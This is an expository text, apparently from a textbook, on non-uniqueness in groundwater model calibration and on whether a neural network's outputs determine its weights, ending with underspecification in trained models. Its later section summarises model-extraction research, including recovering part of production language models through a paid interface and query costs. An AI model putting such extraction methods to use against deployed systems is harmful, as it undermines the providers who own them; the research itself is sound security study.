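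Groundwater age, the time since the water entered the aquifer, can separate recharge from transmissivity. In the strip between two streams, doubling both left the heads unchanged. Suppose the aquifer is uniform and has a thickness b of 20 metres, and ignore the small height of the mound. Water moves down from the water table at a speed of R/n, and this speed falls steadily to zero at the base. The age at depth z is therefore

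t = (n b/R) ln(b/(b − z))

With a porosity of 0.2, water 10 metres down is about 15 years old if recharge is 0.0005 metres a day and 7.6 years old if recharge is twice that. The formula does not include transmissivity, so if the porosity is known, the age gives the recharge and the heads then give the transmissivity. *Calibrating Groundwater Models*, part of the Groundwater Project's online textbook, says that age tracers could overcome some of the non-uniqueness of calibration to heads alone.

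Hydrogeologists calculate groundwater age from tracer concentrations, and a sample may contain a mixture of younger and older water. Schilling, Cook and Brunner (2019), in *Beyond Classical Observations in Hydrogeology*, warn that this calculation can rest on unsuitable assumptions whose effects are hard to detect later. Modellers can instead simulate the concentrations, but this takes longer to compute and adds parameters that also need values.

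Their review covers models calibrated with these less common kinds of data. Tracer concentrations and measured flows between surface water and groundwater improved most of the models. Even simplified treatments of tracers gave significantly better calibrations than heads and streamflow alone.

Moving water carries heat, so the temperature beneath a stream bed depends on how fast water flows through the bed. Temperature data improved the simulation of heat but often made every other output worse. They could improve the simulated flow only if the measurements came from within 2 metres of the boundary between surface water and groundwater. A likely reason is that heat also spreads through the sediment, so the model needs thermal properties that are also uncertain.

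Modellers who combine several kinds of data must also decide how much weight to give each. Head measurements usually far outnumber flow measurements and can dominate the misfit. Many modellers therefore give each kind a similar total weight, but Schilling and colleagues say no single scheme is best and recommend testing several.

### How much data recharge estimation needs

Knowling and Werner (2016), in *Estimability of recharge through groundwater model calibration*, tested how well calibration can recover recharge at the scale of a real aquifer. They treated a detailed steady-state model of the Uley South Basin in South Australia as the truth, generated observations from it, and tried to estimate the recharge from those observations.

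Reducing the error in average recharge to below 10 per cent required more than 100 conductivity values as preferred values in the regularisation, about one per 1.3 square kilometres of the 129-square-kilometre basin. The study concludes that estimating steady recharge this way may be impractical at real sites because it needs unrealistic amounts of head and conductivity data.

Adding the groundwater discharge to the sea reduced the error in average recharge but did not improve the map of where recharge was high or low. Adding pumping data improved both. This is what we would expect from the flow equation, because the discharge to the sea is a single total, whereas each pumping well is a known flow at a known place.

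### When two kinds of data conflict

A second kind of data narrows the range only if the model can reproduce both kinds at once. Suppose a modeller assumes that the sand between the two lakes is uniform and knows that its porosity is 0.2. The total flow then requires a conductivity of 30 metres a day, but the first arrival of the tracer requires 50. The modeller could take this mismatch as evidence that the sand is not uniform, or could compromise on 40, which fits neither measurement.

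Pool, Fowler and colleagues (2026), in *Multivariate calibration can increase simulated discharge uncertainty and model equifinality*, found such a conflict in models of river catchments. They modelled 12 Australian catchments with SIMHYD, which represents a whole catchment as three water stores with seven parameters. For each catchment they ran 100,000 random parameter sets and kept the 100 that best matched the streamflow. They then repeated the selection with a score that combined streamflow and evapotranspiration, the water that returns to the air from soil and plants.

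With the added data, the average range of simulated streamflow widened in 11 of the 12 catchments, when it should have narrowed. The accepted models also differed more in how water reached the river, whether over the surface, through the soil or from groundwater. For the Litchfield catchment, they covered 14 per cent of the possible combinations of these routes after calibration to streamflow alone and 41 per cent after calibration to both kinds of data.

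The parameter sets that fitted streamflow best and those that fitted evapotranspiration best lay in separate regions. The sets with the best combined score were compromises that were widely spread and often in neither region. Satellite estimates and ground-based tower measurements of evapotranspiration gave the same pattern, so Pool and colleagues doubt that poor data caused it. They think SIMHYD's structure is the likelier cause, perhaps the way it represents soil.

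The range was also wider partly because the method always kept 100 parameter sets, however poorly they fitted. A rule requiring a good fit to each kind of data separately would have rejected every set. Either result helps test the model. The same could happen with an aquifer model calibrated to heads and tracers, though this experiment did not use heads.

### Pumping each well in turn

Measuring heads in the same wells under different flows also provides new information. The method of Giudici and colleagues showed that two complete head maps whose flow lines cross everywhere leave only one unknown multiplier on transmissivity. Hydraulic tomography applies a similar idea to a limited number of wells. A team pumps one well at a known rate, records the heads in the others, lets the water levels recover, and then pumps the next. The modeller looks for one set of properties that reproduces all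 the tests. *Hydraulic Tomography and the Impact of A Priori Information* (Bohling, Zhan and colleagues, 2003) describes a variant in which each test pumps from a different depth interval in a well.

The tests provide less information than the number of records suggests. Pumping each of 11 wells in turn while observing the other ten produces 110 records. But at equal pumping rates, the drawdown in well A when B is pumped is the same as the drawdown in B when A is pumped. The second record of each pair can help average out noise but contains nothing new about the aquifer, which leaves 55 different records. In *Redundant and Nonredundant Information for Model Calibration or Hydraulic Tomography*, Wen, Chen and colleagues calculated that the head observed late in a test depends most strongly on transmissivity around the pumped well and around the observation well. Moving either well therefore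 provides information about a different part of the aquifer.

### Conditions for a unique answer

Yeh and colleagues derived conditions under which heads determine both conductivity and storage at every point. The modeller must know the flow across the boundaries, all sources and sinks, and the head everywhere at three or more times, including the start. The head must also change everywhere between those times. Each interval between two measurements gives one water budget for each small piece of aquifer, so finding the two unknowns requires at least two intervals. The known boundary flows serve the same purpose as Nelson's known conductivity in every stream tube.

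A test of the conditions used a simulated vertical section of 200 cells in two layers. Given the boundary flow and exact heads at every grid point at three times, the calibration program recovered the conductivity and storage of all 200 cells without regularisation.

Yeh and colleagues accept that these conditions are practically impossible to meet at a real site, so they also tried 12 wells. They first treated each layer as uniform and used one well in each, which gave a unique answer that depended on which wells they chose. With one pair, they estimated a conductivity of 16.2 centimetres a minute for the lower layer and 2.0 for the upper. With another pair, they estimated 0.6 for the lower layer and 10.5 for the upper, which made the upper layer appear more conductive.

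They then used all 12 wells under the natural flow, modelling the aquifer both as two uniform layers and with a separate value for every cell. Finally, they simulated tomography by pumping three of the wells in turn, each time recording four heads in each of the other 11, for a total of 132 heads. The cell-by-cell estimates used statistical assumptions about how properties vary, but no information about the layers. The last column of the table shows each model's error in forecasting the total outflow under a different flow.

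| Estimate | Average conductivity, lower layer (cm/min) | Average conductivity, upper layer (cm/min) | Error in forecast outflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 16.8 | 5.1 | – |
| Two uniform layers | 18.8 | 3.4 | +12% |
| Every cell, natural flow | 15.0 | 6.0 | −4% |
| Every cell, tomography | 16.4 | 5.5 | +2% |

Tomography gave the best estimates, but they still lacked much of the detail. The estimated conductivities in the lower layer had only 57 per cent of the true variance.

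### Whether tomography can remove non-uniqueness

Bohling and Butler (2010), in *Inherent Limitations of Hydraulic Tomography*, are less optimistic than Yeh and colleagues, who attribute non-uniqueness entirely to missing information. Bohling (2007), in *Regularized Inversion of Tomographic Pumping Tests*, had said that analysing several tests together can help reduce non-uniqueness. But in simulations based on two field experiments, Bohling and Butler found that a high degree of it remained even after a joint analysis of many carefully controlled tests. They concluded that no feasible amount of tomography data would remove the need for regularisation, and recommended combining tomography with other methods, such as geophysical surveys.

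The results in Wen and colleagues' defence of tomography show the same limit. They simulated tests in an aquifer whose properties they knew, using nine wells for both pumping and observation. The calibrated model reproduced the 504 drawdowns with a correlation of 1.000, but its map of log transmissivity had a correlation of only 0.832 with the true map. When they simulated pumping two new wells and compared drawdowns mostly in wells the calibration had not used, the correlation was still 0.996, but the average error was about eight times as large. The model was therefore good at forecasting drawdown within the well field even where its map was wrong.

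More varied pumping improves the map of an aquifer but still leaves its properties partly unresolved. Patterson and Cardiff (2025), in *Multi‐Frequency Oscillatory Hydraulic Tomography Improves Heterogeneity Imaging and Resolution and Reduces Uncertainty*, simulated tests with nine wells 20 metres apart, in which the pumping rate rose and fell at up to six frequencies. The tests could show features about half as wide as the well spacing, and adding frequencies sharpened the image. But measuring the size and delay of the response at each frequency for all 36 pairs of wells gave at most 432 numbers, while the model had 10,000 cells, each with an unknown transmissivity and storativity. In a linear analysis, the data did not fully resolve transmissivity at any point, even without noise.

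A wrong geological model can also fit such tests after calibration. *On the importance of geological data for hydraulic tomography analysis* (Zhao, Illman and Berg, 2016) describes laboratory sandbox experiments in which accurate and inaccurate geological models could both fit the calibration data well, but an inaccurate one could then predict other tests poorly.

The two positions on exact non-uniqueness are compatible. Yeh and colleagues describe the information that would make the answer unique, and Bohling and Butler describe what happens at sites where nobody can obtain that information. The first position is misleading only if a reader assumes that a larger survey could supply all the "missing information".

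Noise is hard to set aside, although Yeh and colleagues treat it as a matter of solution technique. In one of their experiments, they supplied the true conductivities and estimated only storage. Rounding the heads to the nearest tenth of a millimetre made the estimated storage values wrong, even though the answer was still unique. The sensors in the field tests that Wen and colleagues describe were precise only to 1 millimetre.

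### All possible boundary experiments

In 1980 the mathematician Alberto Calderón asked whether an unlimited number of voltage and current measurements on the surface of a body would determine the electrical conductivity inside it. Steady groundwater flow without sources obeys the same equation, ∇·(K∇h) = 0, with hydraulic conductivity K in place of electrical conductivity, head h in place of voltage, and water flow in place of current.

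In the groundwater version, the experimenter sets a pattern of heads f along the whole edge of the aquifer and measures the flow across every point of that edge. Repeating this for every possible pattern gives a complete table of results, which mathematicians write as

Λ_K : f → K ∂h/∂n

where ∂h/∂n is the slope of the head across the edge. Calderón's problem is whether two different conductivity fields can have the same table.

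Mathematicians have proved that two different conductivity patterns cannot produce the same measurements at the edge of a region, under certain conditions. The proofs assume that conductivity at each point is the same in every direction and lies between two positive limits, and that the measurements are exact and cover the whole edge. John Sylvester and Gunther Uhlmann proved the result for smooth conductivities in three dimensions in 1987, and later proofs cover rougher ones. In two dimensions, Adrian Nachman proved it for fairly smooth conductivities in 1996. Kari Astala and Lassi Päivärinta extended it in 2006 to conductivities with arbitrary jumps, in a region without holes.

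Whether conductivity is identifiable therefore depends on how many experiments are available. One steady flow leaves an unknown multiplier for every flow line, even if heads are known everywhere in the aquifer. Many pumping tests constrain the field much more tightly, but infinitely many detailed fields still fit any finite set of readings. The results of all possible boundary experiments together determine the field uniquely, even without measurements inside the aquifer.

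Unknown recharge would still be a problem, because some patterns of it would be undetectable even with the complete table. For any change in the heads that fades to zero before it reaches the edge, some pattern of added and removed recharge would produce exactly that change without affecting the head or flow at the edge.

Uniqueness also fails if conductivity depends on direction, as it does in layered sediments, where water usually moves more easily along the layers than across them. Luc Tartar pointed out the reason. Imagine the aquifer drawn on a rubber sheet with its edge pinned down, and let Φ be a smooth stretching of the interior. The stretched aquifer has the same table as the original if its conductivity is

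K′ = (DΦ K DΦᵀ)/|det DΦ|

Here K is a matrix that describes conductivity in each direction, DΦ is the matrix of derivatives of Φ, and K′ is evaluated at the point's new position. The table depends only on the integral of ∇h·K∇h over the aquifer for each pattern of edge heads, and the formula keeps that integral the same. Infinitely many stretchings are possible, so infinitely many aquifers with direction-dependent conductivity produce the same table. A head measured in a well at a known place inside the aquifer could rule out some of them, because stretching generally changes the head there.

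Even where the answer is unique, small measurement errors can make it badly wrong. Suppose a circular aquifer has a central block with half the aquifer's radius and ten times the conductivity of the surrounding material. If the head rises and falls once around the edge, the block increases the flow across the edge by 51 per cent. If the head rises and falls five times, the increase is 0.16 per cent, and if it does so ten times, the increase is less than two parts in a million. Finer detail near the centre requires these rapidly varying patterns, but their effect almost vanishes on the way to the centre and back.

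Giovanni Alessandrini proved in 1988 that, for sufficiently smooth conductivities in three dimensions, the error in the estimated conductivity shrinks at least as fast as a power of 1/ln(1/ε), where ε is the measurement error. Niculae Mandache showed in 2001 that no essentially better general guarantee is possible. If the error in the estimate were proportional to 1/ln(1/ε), halving it would require improving the measurement accuracy from one part in a thousand to one part in a million.

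## What complete input–output behaviour determines about a network's weights

In Calderón's problem, complete data from the edge of an aquifer determine the conductivity everywhere, under certain conditions. The comparable data for a neural network, its exact output for every possible input, never determine every weight, because some changes to the weights cancel out before they reach the output. For many networks, however, mathematicians have proved that every other change alters the output for some input.

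### Changes that cancel out

A network's hidden units are the units between its input and its output. If two hidden units in the same layer swap places and keep their incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer adds up the same numbers in a different order. A layer of 128 units can be ordered in about 4 × 10²¹⁵ ways, all of which give the same outputs.

ReLU units also have a free scale. For any positive number λ, ReLU(λz) equals λ·ReLU(z). Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and constant by λ and dividing its outgoing weights by λ therefore has no effect on later layers. For example,

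3·ReLU(2x − 1) = 1.5·ReLU(4x − 2)

for every x. At x = 2, the left side is 3 × 3 and the right side is 1.5 × 6. Each hidden unit has its own λ, much as each stream tube in an aquifer has its own unknown multiplier on conductivity.

Some networks use the S-shaped function tanh instead of ReLU. It is an odd function, which means that tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so

a·tanh(wx + b) = (−a)·tanh(−wx − b)

Reversing the sign of every weight attached to a tanh unit leaves the network's output unchanged. This gives each tanh unit one alternative set of weights, whereas rescaling gives each ReLU unit a continuous range of them.

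Large language models also contain attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the matrix X holds the activations for one token in each row. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies X by a matrix W_Q to produce "queries" and by a matrix W_K to produce "keys". The product of one token's query and another's key is a score that sets how much the first token draws on the second:

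scores = (X W_Q)(X W_K)ᵀ = X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ

For any invertible matrix A, replacing W_Q with W_Q·A and W_K with W_K·A^(−T), where A^(−T) is the transpose of A's inverse, leaves every score unchanged. This is because the product W_Q W_Kᵀ becomes W_Q A A⁻¹ W_Kᵀ, which equals the original. If each query has 64 entries, A contains 4,096 numbers that can vary freely in each head. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes a similar freedom in the matrices that carry a head's result to the output. Reordering the heads also leaves the output unchanged.

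Researchers call these changes symmetries. In their work, "identifiable" weights are weights that the outputs determine up to the symmetries.

### Uniqueness theorems for tanh networks

Robert Hecht-Nielsen asked whether two networks with the same outputs must be related by such symmetries. In 1992 Héctor Sussmann proved that they must if both are tanh networks with one hidden layer and neither contains an unnecessary unit. A unit is unnecessary if its outgoing weights are zero, if its activation never changes, or if it duplicates another unit, possibly with its sign reversed. In *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019) summarise the early literature as showing that, under some conditions on the weights, the outputs determine the network up to the symmetries of its activation function.

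Fefferman (1994), in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, extended the result to tanh networks with any number of layers. The outputs then determine the number of layers and units as well as the weights, up to the order of the units and their signs. The theorem requires that

- no weight or constant is zero
- the constants within a layer differ in absolute value
- when one unit feeds two units in the next layer, the ratio of the two weights is not a fraction with a small denominator, where the limit on the denominator depends on the width of the layer.

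Weights drawn at random from a continuous range meet these conditions with probability one.

Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, outline the proof. It treats the output as a function of a single input t and extends t to the complex numbers. Fefferman and Markel use tanh(z/2), which becomes infinite when z is an odd multiple of πi. A first-layer unit with weight w and constant θ therefore becomes infinite at

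t = (−θ + (2m + 1)πi)/w

for every whole number m. These points, called poles, lie on a vertical line in the complex plane. The distance between neighbouring poles is 2π/|w|, which gives the size of the weight, and the line's position then gives the constant, up to a shared sign. Around each of these poles, infinitely many poles of the second layer crowd together, and poles of the third layer crowd around those. The number of levels of crowding gives the number of layers, and the pattern at each level gives the next set of weights.

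This proof is not a practical method, because extending a measured function to complex numbers greatly magnifies any measurement error, but it does show that the outputs contain the information. Because tanh is analytic, exact outputs over any small range of inputs determine the outputs everywhere else, which is not true of ReLU networks.

### Finding the weights of a ReLU network from its bends

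A ReLU network's output is made of linear pieces joined at bends, which occur where a hidden unit switches on or off. For example, the function 3·ReLU(2x − 1) is zero up to x = 0.5 and then rises with a slope of 6. If we write this function as a·ReLU(wx + b), the position of the bend gives b/w = −0.5, and the change in slope gives a·w = 6. These two equations leave the unit's scale undetermined, because multiplying w and b by any positive number and dividing a by the same number gives the same function.

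With two inputs, a first-layer unit switches along the straight line w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b = 0. The line's direction gives the ratio of w₁ to w₂, and its position gives b relative to them. With three inputs the line becomes a plane, and with more than three it becomes a hyperplane.

Units in the second hidden layer receive inputs that already have bends, so their switching boundaries change direction where they cross a first-layer boundary, while the first-layer boundary continues straight. An observer can use these crossings to tell which layer each boundary belongs to. Once the first layer is known, the same method applies to the next.

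David Rolnick and Konrad Kording turned this idea into an algorithm in 2020. Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres explain in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2023) that the algorithm can reconstruct a network's layout and weights if every unit's boundary crosses the boundaries of all the units in the layers just before and after it.

Bends make identification easier than it would be in a purely linear network, in which the outputs reveal only the product of the weight matrices. Bagherian, Gornet and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained System Identification of Nonlinear Neural Circuits*, proved this for networks with one hidden layer and a direct linear connection from input to output. Their theorem also requires that no first-layer weight is negative, and the reason is the identity

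ReLU(z) = ReLU(−z) + z

Without the sign condition, the direct connection could compensate for reversing a unit by supplying the missing z, so the outputs would not determine which side of the boundary the unit is active on.

Bagherian and colleagues were interested in the retina, where biologists often know whether a cell excites or inhibits its neighbours, and therefore the signs of its weights. In simulated circuits with about 500 unknown weights, fitting recovered most of the weights when the researchers fixed the signs and failed when they did not. The known signs have the same role as independent geological evidence in an aquifer model.

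### What the ReLU theorems guarantee

The theorems for ReLU networks differ in which networks they cover and how much of the behaviour they need. In 2020 Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert studied networks whose layers never get wider from input to output. They proved that every such layout has at least one setting of the weights that the outputs over any small region of inputs determine, up to reordering and rescaling the neurons. The proof compares this setting only with other "generic" settings, meaning those free of special coincidences.

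In *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability*, Stock and Gribonval (2021) found necessary and sufficient conditions for the weights of a network with one hidden layer to be identifiable. For deeper networks, they found conditions under which a finite set of inputs is enough to distinguish the weights from all nearby weights, except those that differ only by rescaling. This guarantee is weaker because a very different set of weights could still produce the same outputs.

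Bona-Pellissier and colleagues gave conditions for a particular deep network and a particular region of tested inputs. In outline, they require that

- no layer is wider than the one before it, and the rows of each weight matrix are independent
- every hidden unit switches on or off somewhere inside the tested region
- later layers do not cancel the resulting bend
- bends from later layers do not join up to look like a complete first-layer boundary.

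If two networks of the same layout both meet these conditions and agree throughout the region, their weights are the same up to order and scale. They therefore also agree on every input outside the region. The region must have some volume, so the theorem does not apply to a finite list of test inputs, however long.

More recent work covers almost every layout. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, proved that identifiable weights exist whenever the input and every hidden layer have at least two units, even if later layers get wider. They compared these weights with all others, not only generic ones. "Most" in the title refers to layouts. For a given layout, the identifiable weights fill a region of nonzero volume, but it could be a small part of all possible weights.

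Their result also gives the size of the Jacobian's null space when the outputs carry as much information as possible about the weights. The Jacobian, which Carrera and Neuman's test uses for aquifers, here has a row for each output at each test input and a column for each weight. Its highest possible rank is the number of weights minus the number of hidden units. A network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden units and 10 outputs has 101,770 weights, so the highest rank is 101,642. The null space then has 128 dimensions, one for the scale of each hidden unit.

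### Redundant and inactive units

If a hidden unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output. Duplicate units also leave weights undetermined. For example, 3·ReLU(2x − 1) can be written as ReLU(2x − 1) + 2·ReLU(2x − 1), or with any other pair of outgoing weights that add up to 3. When units have the same incoming weights and bias, the network's outputs can therefore determine only the sum of their outgoing weights.

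Several units can also be ambiguous together when none of them is redundant. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues give the example

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)

The three expressions in brackets add up to zero, so reversing the sign of all three leaves f unchanged. For the input (0, 1), the original network has one active unit, which contributes 2, while the reversed network has two, which contribute 1 each. The layer has three units but only two inputs, so it does not meet the condition on width.

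Inactive units are those that never switch on for the inputs tested. A unit that is always on causes the same difficulty, because it never produces a bend. Another example from Bona-Pellissier and colleagues is the network

f(x) = ReLU(x + a) − a

with a positive a. If an observer tests only inputs of 1 or more, the output is x whatever the value of a. But for an input of −10, the output is −1 if a is 1 and −5 if a is 5. Both networks pass every test in the permitted range, and they behave differently outside it.

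Grillo and Montúfar constructed deep networks in which removing any unit would change the outputs, but the weights could still vary continuously, in ways other than scaling, with no effect on the outputs. Ambiguity can arise in a deep network when a later layer is entirely off along part of an earlier unit's boundary, because that part of the bend then does not appear in the outputs.

Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, also found networks in which every pair of consecutive layers is identifiable but the whole network is not. Checking two layers at a time can therefore miss an ambiguity. For one class of networks with two hidden layers, they described all the generic weight settings that give the same function and provided a fast algorithm for deciding whether two such settings are equivalent.

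### Experiments that recover weights

A uniqueness theorem does not give a method for finding the weights from a limited number of outputs. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) traces one line of practical work to a 2020 attack by Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Ilya Mironov, who adapted methods from code-breaking. In the largest case, they used 2.9 million queries to recover a ReLU network with about 100,000 weights, with a maximum error in any weight of about one part in a billion.

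*Expand-and-Cluster* (Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that does not depend on bends and also works for tanh and other activation functions. The method trains "student" networks to copy the outputs of the unknown network, called the teacher. A student of the same size as the teacher usually gets stuck at a poor fit, so the students are made several times wider. A wide student that copies the teacher perfectly must contain each of the teacher's units at least once, along with redundant units whose effects cancel or combine.

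To find the teacher's units, the researchers train many students from different random starting points and group hidden units with similar incoming weights. Copies of the teacher's units recur across students, while redundant units vary. The method then merges each group of copies into one unit and discards the rest. This applies the definition of identifiability almost directly, because it keeps only what all the well-fitting networks share.

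Martinelli and colleagues tested it on 150 small artificial teachers designed to be hard to copy. Using students four times as wide as the teacher, they recovered 118 teachers, 111 with exactly the right number of units and seven with up to four extra. For one teacher with four hidden units, none of 20 students of the same size reached a perfect fit, but wider students allowed an exact reconstruction.

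Martinelli and colleagues also tried the method on 15 image classifiers with a single hidden layer of 64 to 256 units. Ten of the reconstructions had less than 10 per cent more units than the original network. The worst, of a ReLU network trained on small colour photographs, had 92 per cent more. The reconstruction of a network with three hidden layers of 30 units had four extra units in the last hidden layer. They limit their claims to small networks, because larger student networks need too much computation to fit closely enough.

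Goldfeder, Roets and colleagues (2024), in *Sequencing the Neurome*, recovered larger networks without adding units. They assumed that they knew the layout and that the network had been trained in the ordinary way from standard random weights. These assumptions exclude most of the weights possible in principle. Their method keeps a group of candidate networks and searches for inputs on which they disagree most, since the true output for such an input rules out the most candidates. A hydrogeologist could choose the next well to pump in the same way.

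Their largest network had 1.6 million weights and one hidden layer, and recovering its weights took 5.5 million queries. Their deepest network had five hidden layers. The recovered weights in both were all accurate to within about 0.0001. The method worked best when the layers gradually narrowed, and it sometimes failed when they narrowed too quickly or too slowly. Networks with a narrow middle and wide ends were especially difficult to recover.

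### Similar outputs from very different weights

Even identifiable weights can be hard to recover, because networks with almost the same outputs may have very different weights. Consider

1000·ReLU(x + 0.000001) − 1000·ReLU(x)

This function is zero for x below −0.000001, rises steeply to 0.001 by x = 0 and stays there. A network that always returns zero differs from it by at most 0.001. With outputs rounded to two decimal places, an observer would see only zeros from both.

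Bona-Pellissier and colleagues describe a general instability result for networks with at least three units in the first hidden layer. The outputs of such networks can approach zero everywhere while every set of weights that produces them grows without limit. In Hadamard's terms, the solution (the weights) may be unique but does not depend continuously on the data (the outputs). Calderón's problem has a similar instability, although the mathematics is different.

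Recovery becomes harder still when the network returns only a label, such as "dog" or "car", instead of numerical scores. A method presented in 2025 recovered ReLU networks from labels in a number of steps that was supposed to grow only moderately with network size. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputes this, arguing that a single unit that is almost always active can stop the recovery. Finding inputs at which such a unit switches between active and inactive becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. The paper's partial remedy is to infer the unit's weights from its effects on deeper layers.

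### Language models

The theorems and experiments above concern networks much simpler than a language model. In January 2026, *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* described identifiability as an open problem for deep networks with ordinary, nonlinear attention. That description concerned a simplified model without the normalisation steps and layer-skipping connections that language models use.

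Later that year, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, proved a uniqueness result for a sum of attention heads. They combined W_Q and W_K into one matrix per head, which removes the freedom to choose A. Two heads with the same matrix act as one, so the outputs cannot show how many there were. After merging such heads and dropping any that contribute nothing, Kim and Kim proved that the outputs determine the remaining set. The proof uses inputs of three tokens, for which a head's output follows the curve

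e^(st)/(2 + e^(st))

as the input varies with t. The number s depends on the head's matrix. Curves with different values of s cannot cancel each other, so no head can hide behind the others.

*Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) addresses the need for infinitely many inputs. Part of its proof shows that, for almost every choice of attention weights and test inputs, finitely many outputs are enough to detect every small change in the weights that is not due to the symmetries. This part gives one case in which the Jacobian has the full rank, then shows that the rank can be lower only in exceptional cases.

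Researchers have also recovered part of some commercial language models. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, extracted the final weight matrix of OpenAI's ada and babbage models through the ordinary paid interface, for less than 20 dollars. This matrix, W, turns the last layer's activations h into a score for every token the model might produce next:

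y = W h

The scores far outnumber the activations, so they can vary in only as many independent directions as h has entries. Counting those directions gives the width of the layer. Carlini and colleagues confirmed widths of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its whole final matrix would cost less than $2,000 in queries.

The weights can be recovered only up to symmetries. For any invertible matrix G, (W G)(G⁻¹h) equals W h, so the scores alone do not determine whether the matrix is W or W G. The recovered matrix shows which combinations of scores the model can produce, but not the individual activations behind them. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves a related result for whole models. Under certain conditions, the final-layer activations of two models with the same behaviour differ only by an invertible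 linear transformation and a constant shift.

One matrix is a small part of a language model. The largest network that Goldfeder and colleagues recovered in full had 1.6 million weights. A model with 10 billion weights has about 6,000 times as many, and their method has not been tested on its layout. These results therefore give no reason to expect that someone could recover all the weights of a leading model from its outputs.

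### Which ambiguities matter

An ambiguity matters for a given question only if sets of properties that fit the data give different answers to it. The table applies this test to four examples.

| Known data | Still undetermined | Unaffected | Affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steady heads in an aquifer with no known flow | A common multiplier on recharge and transmissivity | Every head | The flow into streams |
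| All outputs of a ReLU network | The scale of each hidden unit | Every output | The size of the unit's activation |
| All outputs of an attention head | The matrix A | Every score and output | The individual queries and keys |
| Outputs of ReLU(x + a) − a for inputs of 1 or more | The constant a | Every output in that range | Some outputs for negative inputs |

A ReLU unit's scale doesn't affect the network's output for any input, so no measurement of outputs can reveal it, and nobody needs it to predict what the network will do. The aquifer's multiplier, by contrast, matters to a water authority, which could determine it by gauging the stream.

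The ambiguity in ReLU(x + a) − a and the ambiguity in a hidden unit's scale both concern weights, but the first is more like the aquifer's. The undetermined constant a affects outputs that the observer has not seen, and an input below −a would reveal it. Most real testing leaves similar gaps.

Even networks that differ only by ReLU scaling can respond differently to changes in their activations and to further training. The networks 3·ReLU(2x − 1) and 1.5·ReLU(4x − 2) give the same outputs, but at x = 2 the hidden unit's activation is 3 in the first and 6 in the second. If a researcher overwrites the activation with 1, the outputs become 3 and 1.5. If both networks instead take the same small training step on an example with x = 1, using ordinary gradient descent, the first network's output changes about 2.2 times as much as the second's. A copy that matches a network only "up to scaling"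 therefore reproduces its current behaviour but may behave differently after more training.

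## Networks that behave alike and compute differently

The uniqueness theorems for neural networks assume exact outputs over a continuous range of inputs. People who test AI systems have only a finite list of answers, often without the numerical scores behind them. Networks that give the same answers on such a list can compute them differently, and the difference may show only when someone tries a new kind of input or trains the networks further.

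### A lookup table and a rule

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses by looking up its replies in a store of every sensible conversation up to a certain length, compiled by its programmers. At each turn the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the words exchanged so far and prints the next line. Its replies could be as good as a person's, but Block argued that it would not be intelligent. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) uses a similar lookup table to argue that two systems can produce the same outputs without performing the same computation.

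A smaller case is addition on a 12-hour clock. One program stores all 144 answers in a table. Another adds the two numbers and subtracts 12 if the result is more than 12. The programs give the same answer for every input, but changing their internals can distinguish them. Changing one entry in the table changes one answer, while changing the rule to subtract 11 changes 78.

No network could store every possible sequence of 20 words from a 10,000-word vocabulary, because there are 10⁸⁰ of them. A network's limited size is therefore independent evidence about its mechanism, much as a drilling log is about an aquifer. It can rule out a pure lookup table, but not a mixture of general rules and special cases. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. The network had learned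 many narrow rules, including one that applied only after a move to one particular square when two other squares were occupied.

### What finite tests leave open

Networks can agree throughout the tested range and differ outside it, as the networks ReLU(x + a) − a did for different values of a. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) gives another example, the absolute value |x| and a repeating triangle wave. The two are equal between −1 and 1, but at x = 2 the absolute value is 2 and the wave is back at 0.

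Random testing can put an upper limit on our estimate of how often a network fails, but only for inputs from the same source as the tests. If a network passes 10,000 randomly chosen tests, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 inputs from that source.

Honavar, Keshri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space*, prove that networks with identical predictions have the same error on any data, so test scores cannot distinguish them. By Bayes' rule, someone who thought one such network twice as probable as another before the tests should still think so afterwards, unless they also have another kind of evidence.

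In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues documented the problem in trained systems and called it underspecification. They trained the same kind of network on the same data several times, changing only the random numbers used in training. The networks did about equally well on new data from the same source but differed on harder tests, such as corrupted photographs or retinal images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

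Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen had reported an extreme case shortly before. They trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test. On pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent.

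In 2022 Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn made use of such disagreements. They trained sets of classifiers to agree on labelled examples and disagree on unlabelled ones, and then needed only a few extra labels for the disputed examples to choose between the classifiers.

### Hidden activations in linear networks

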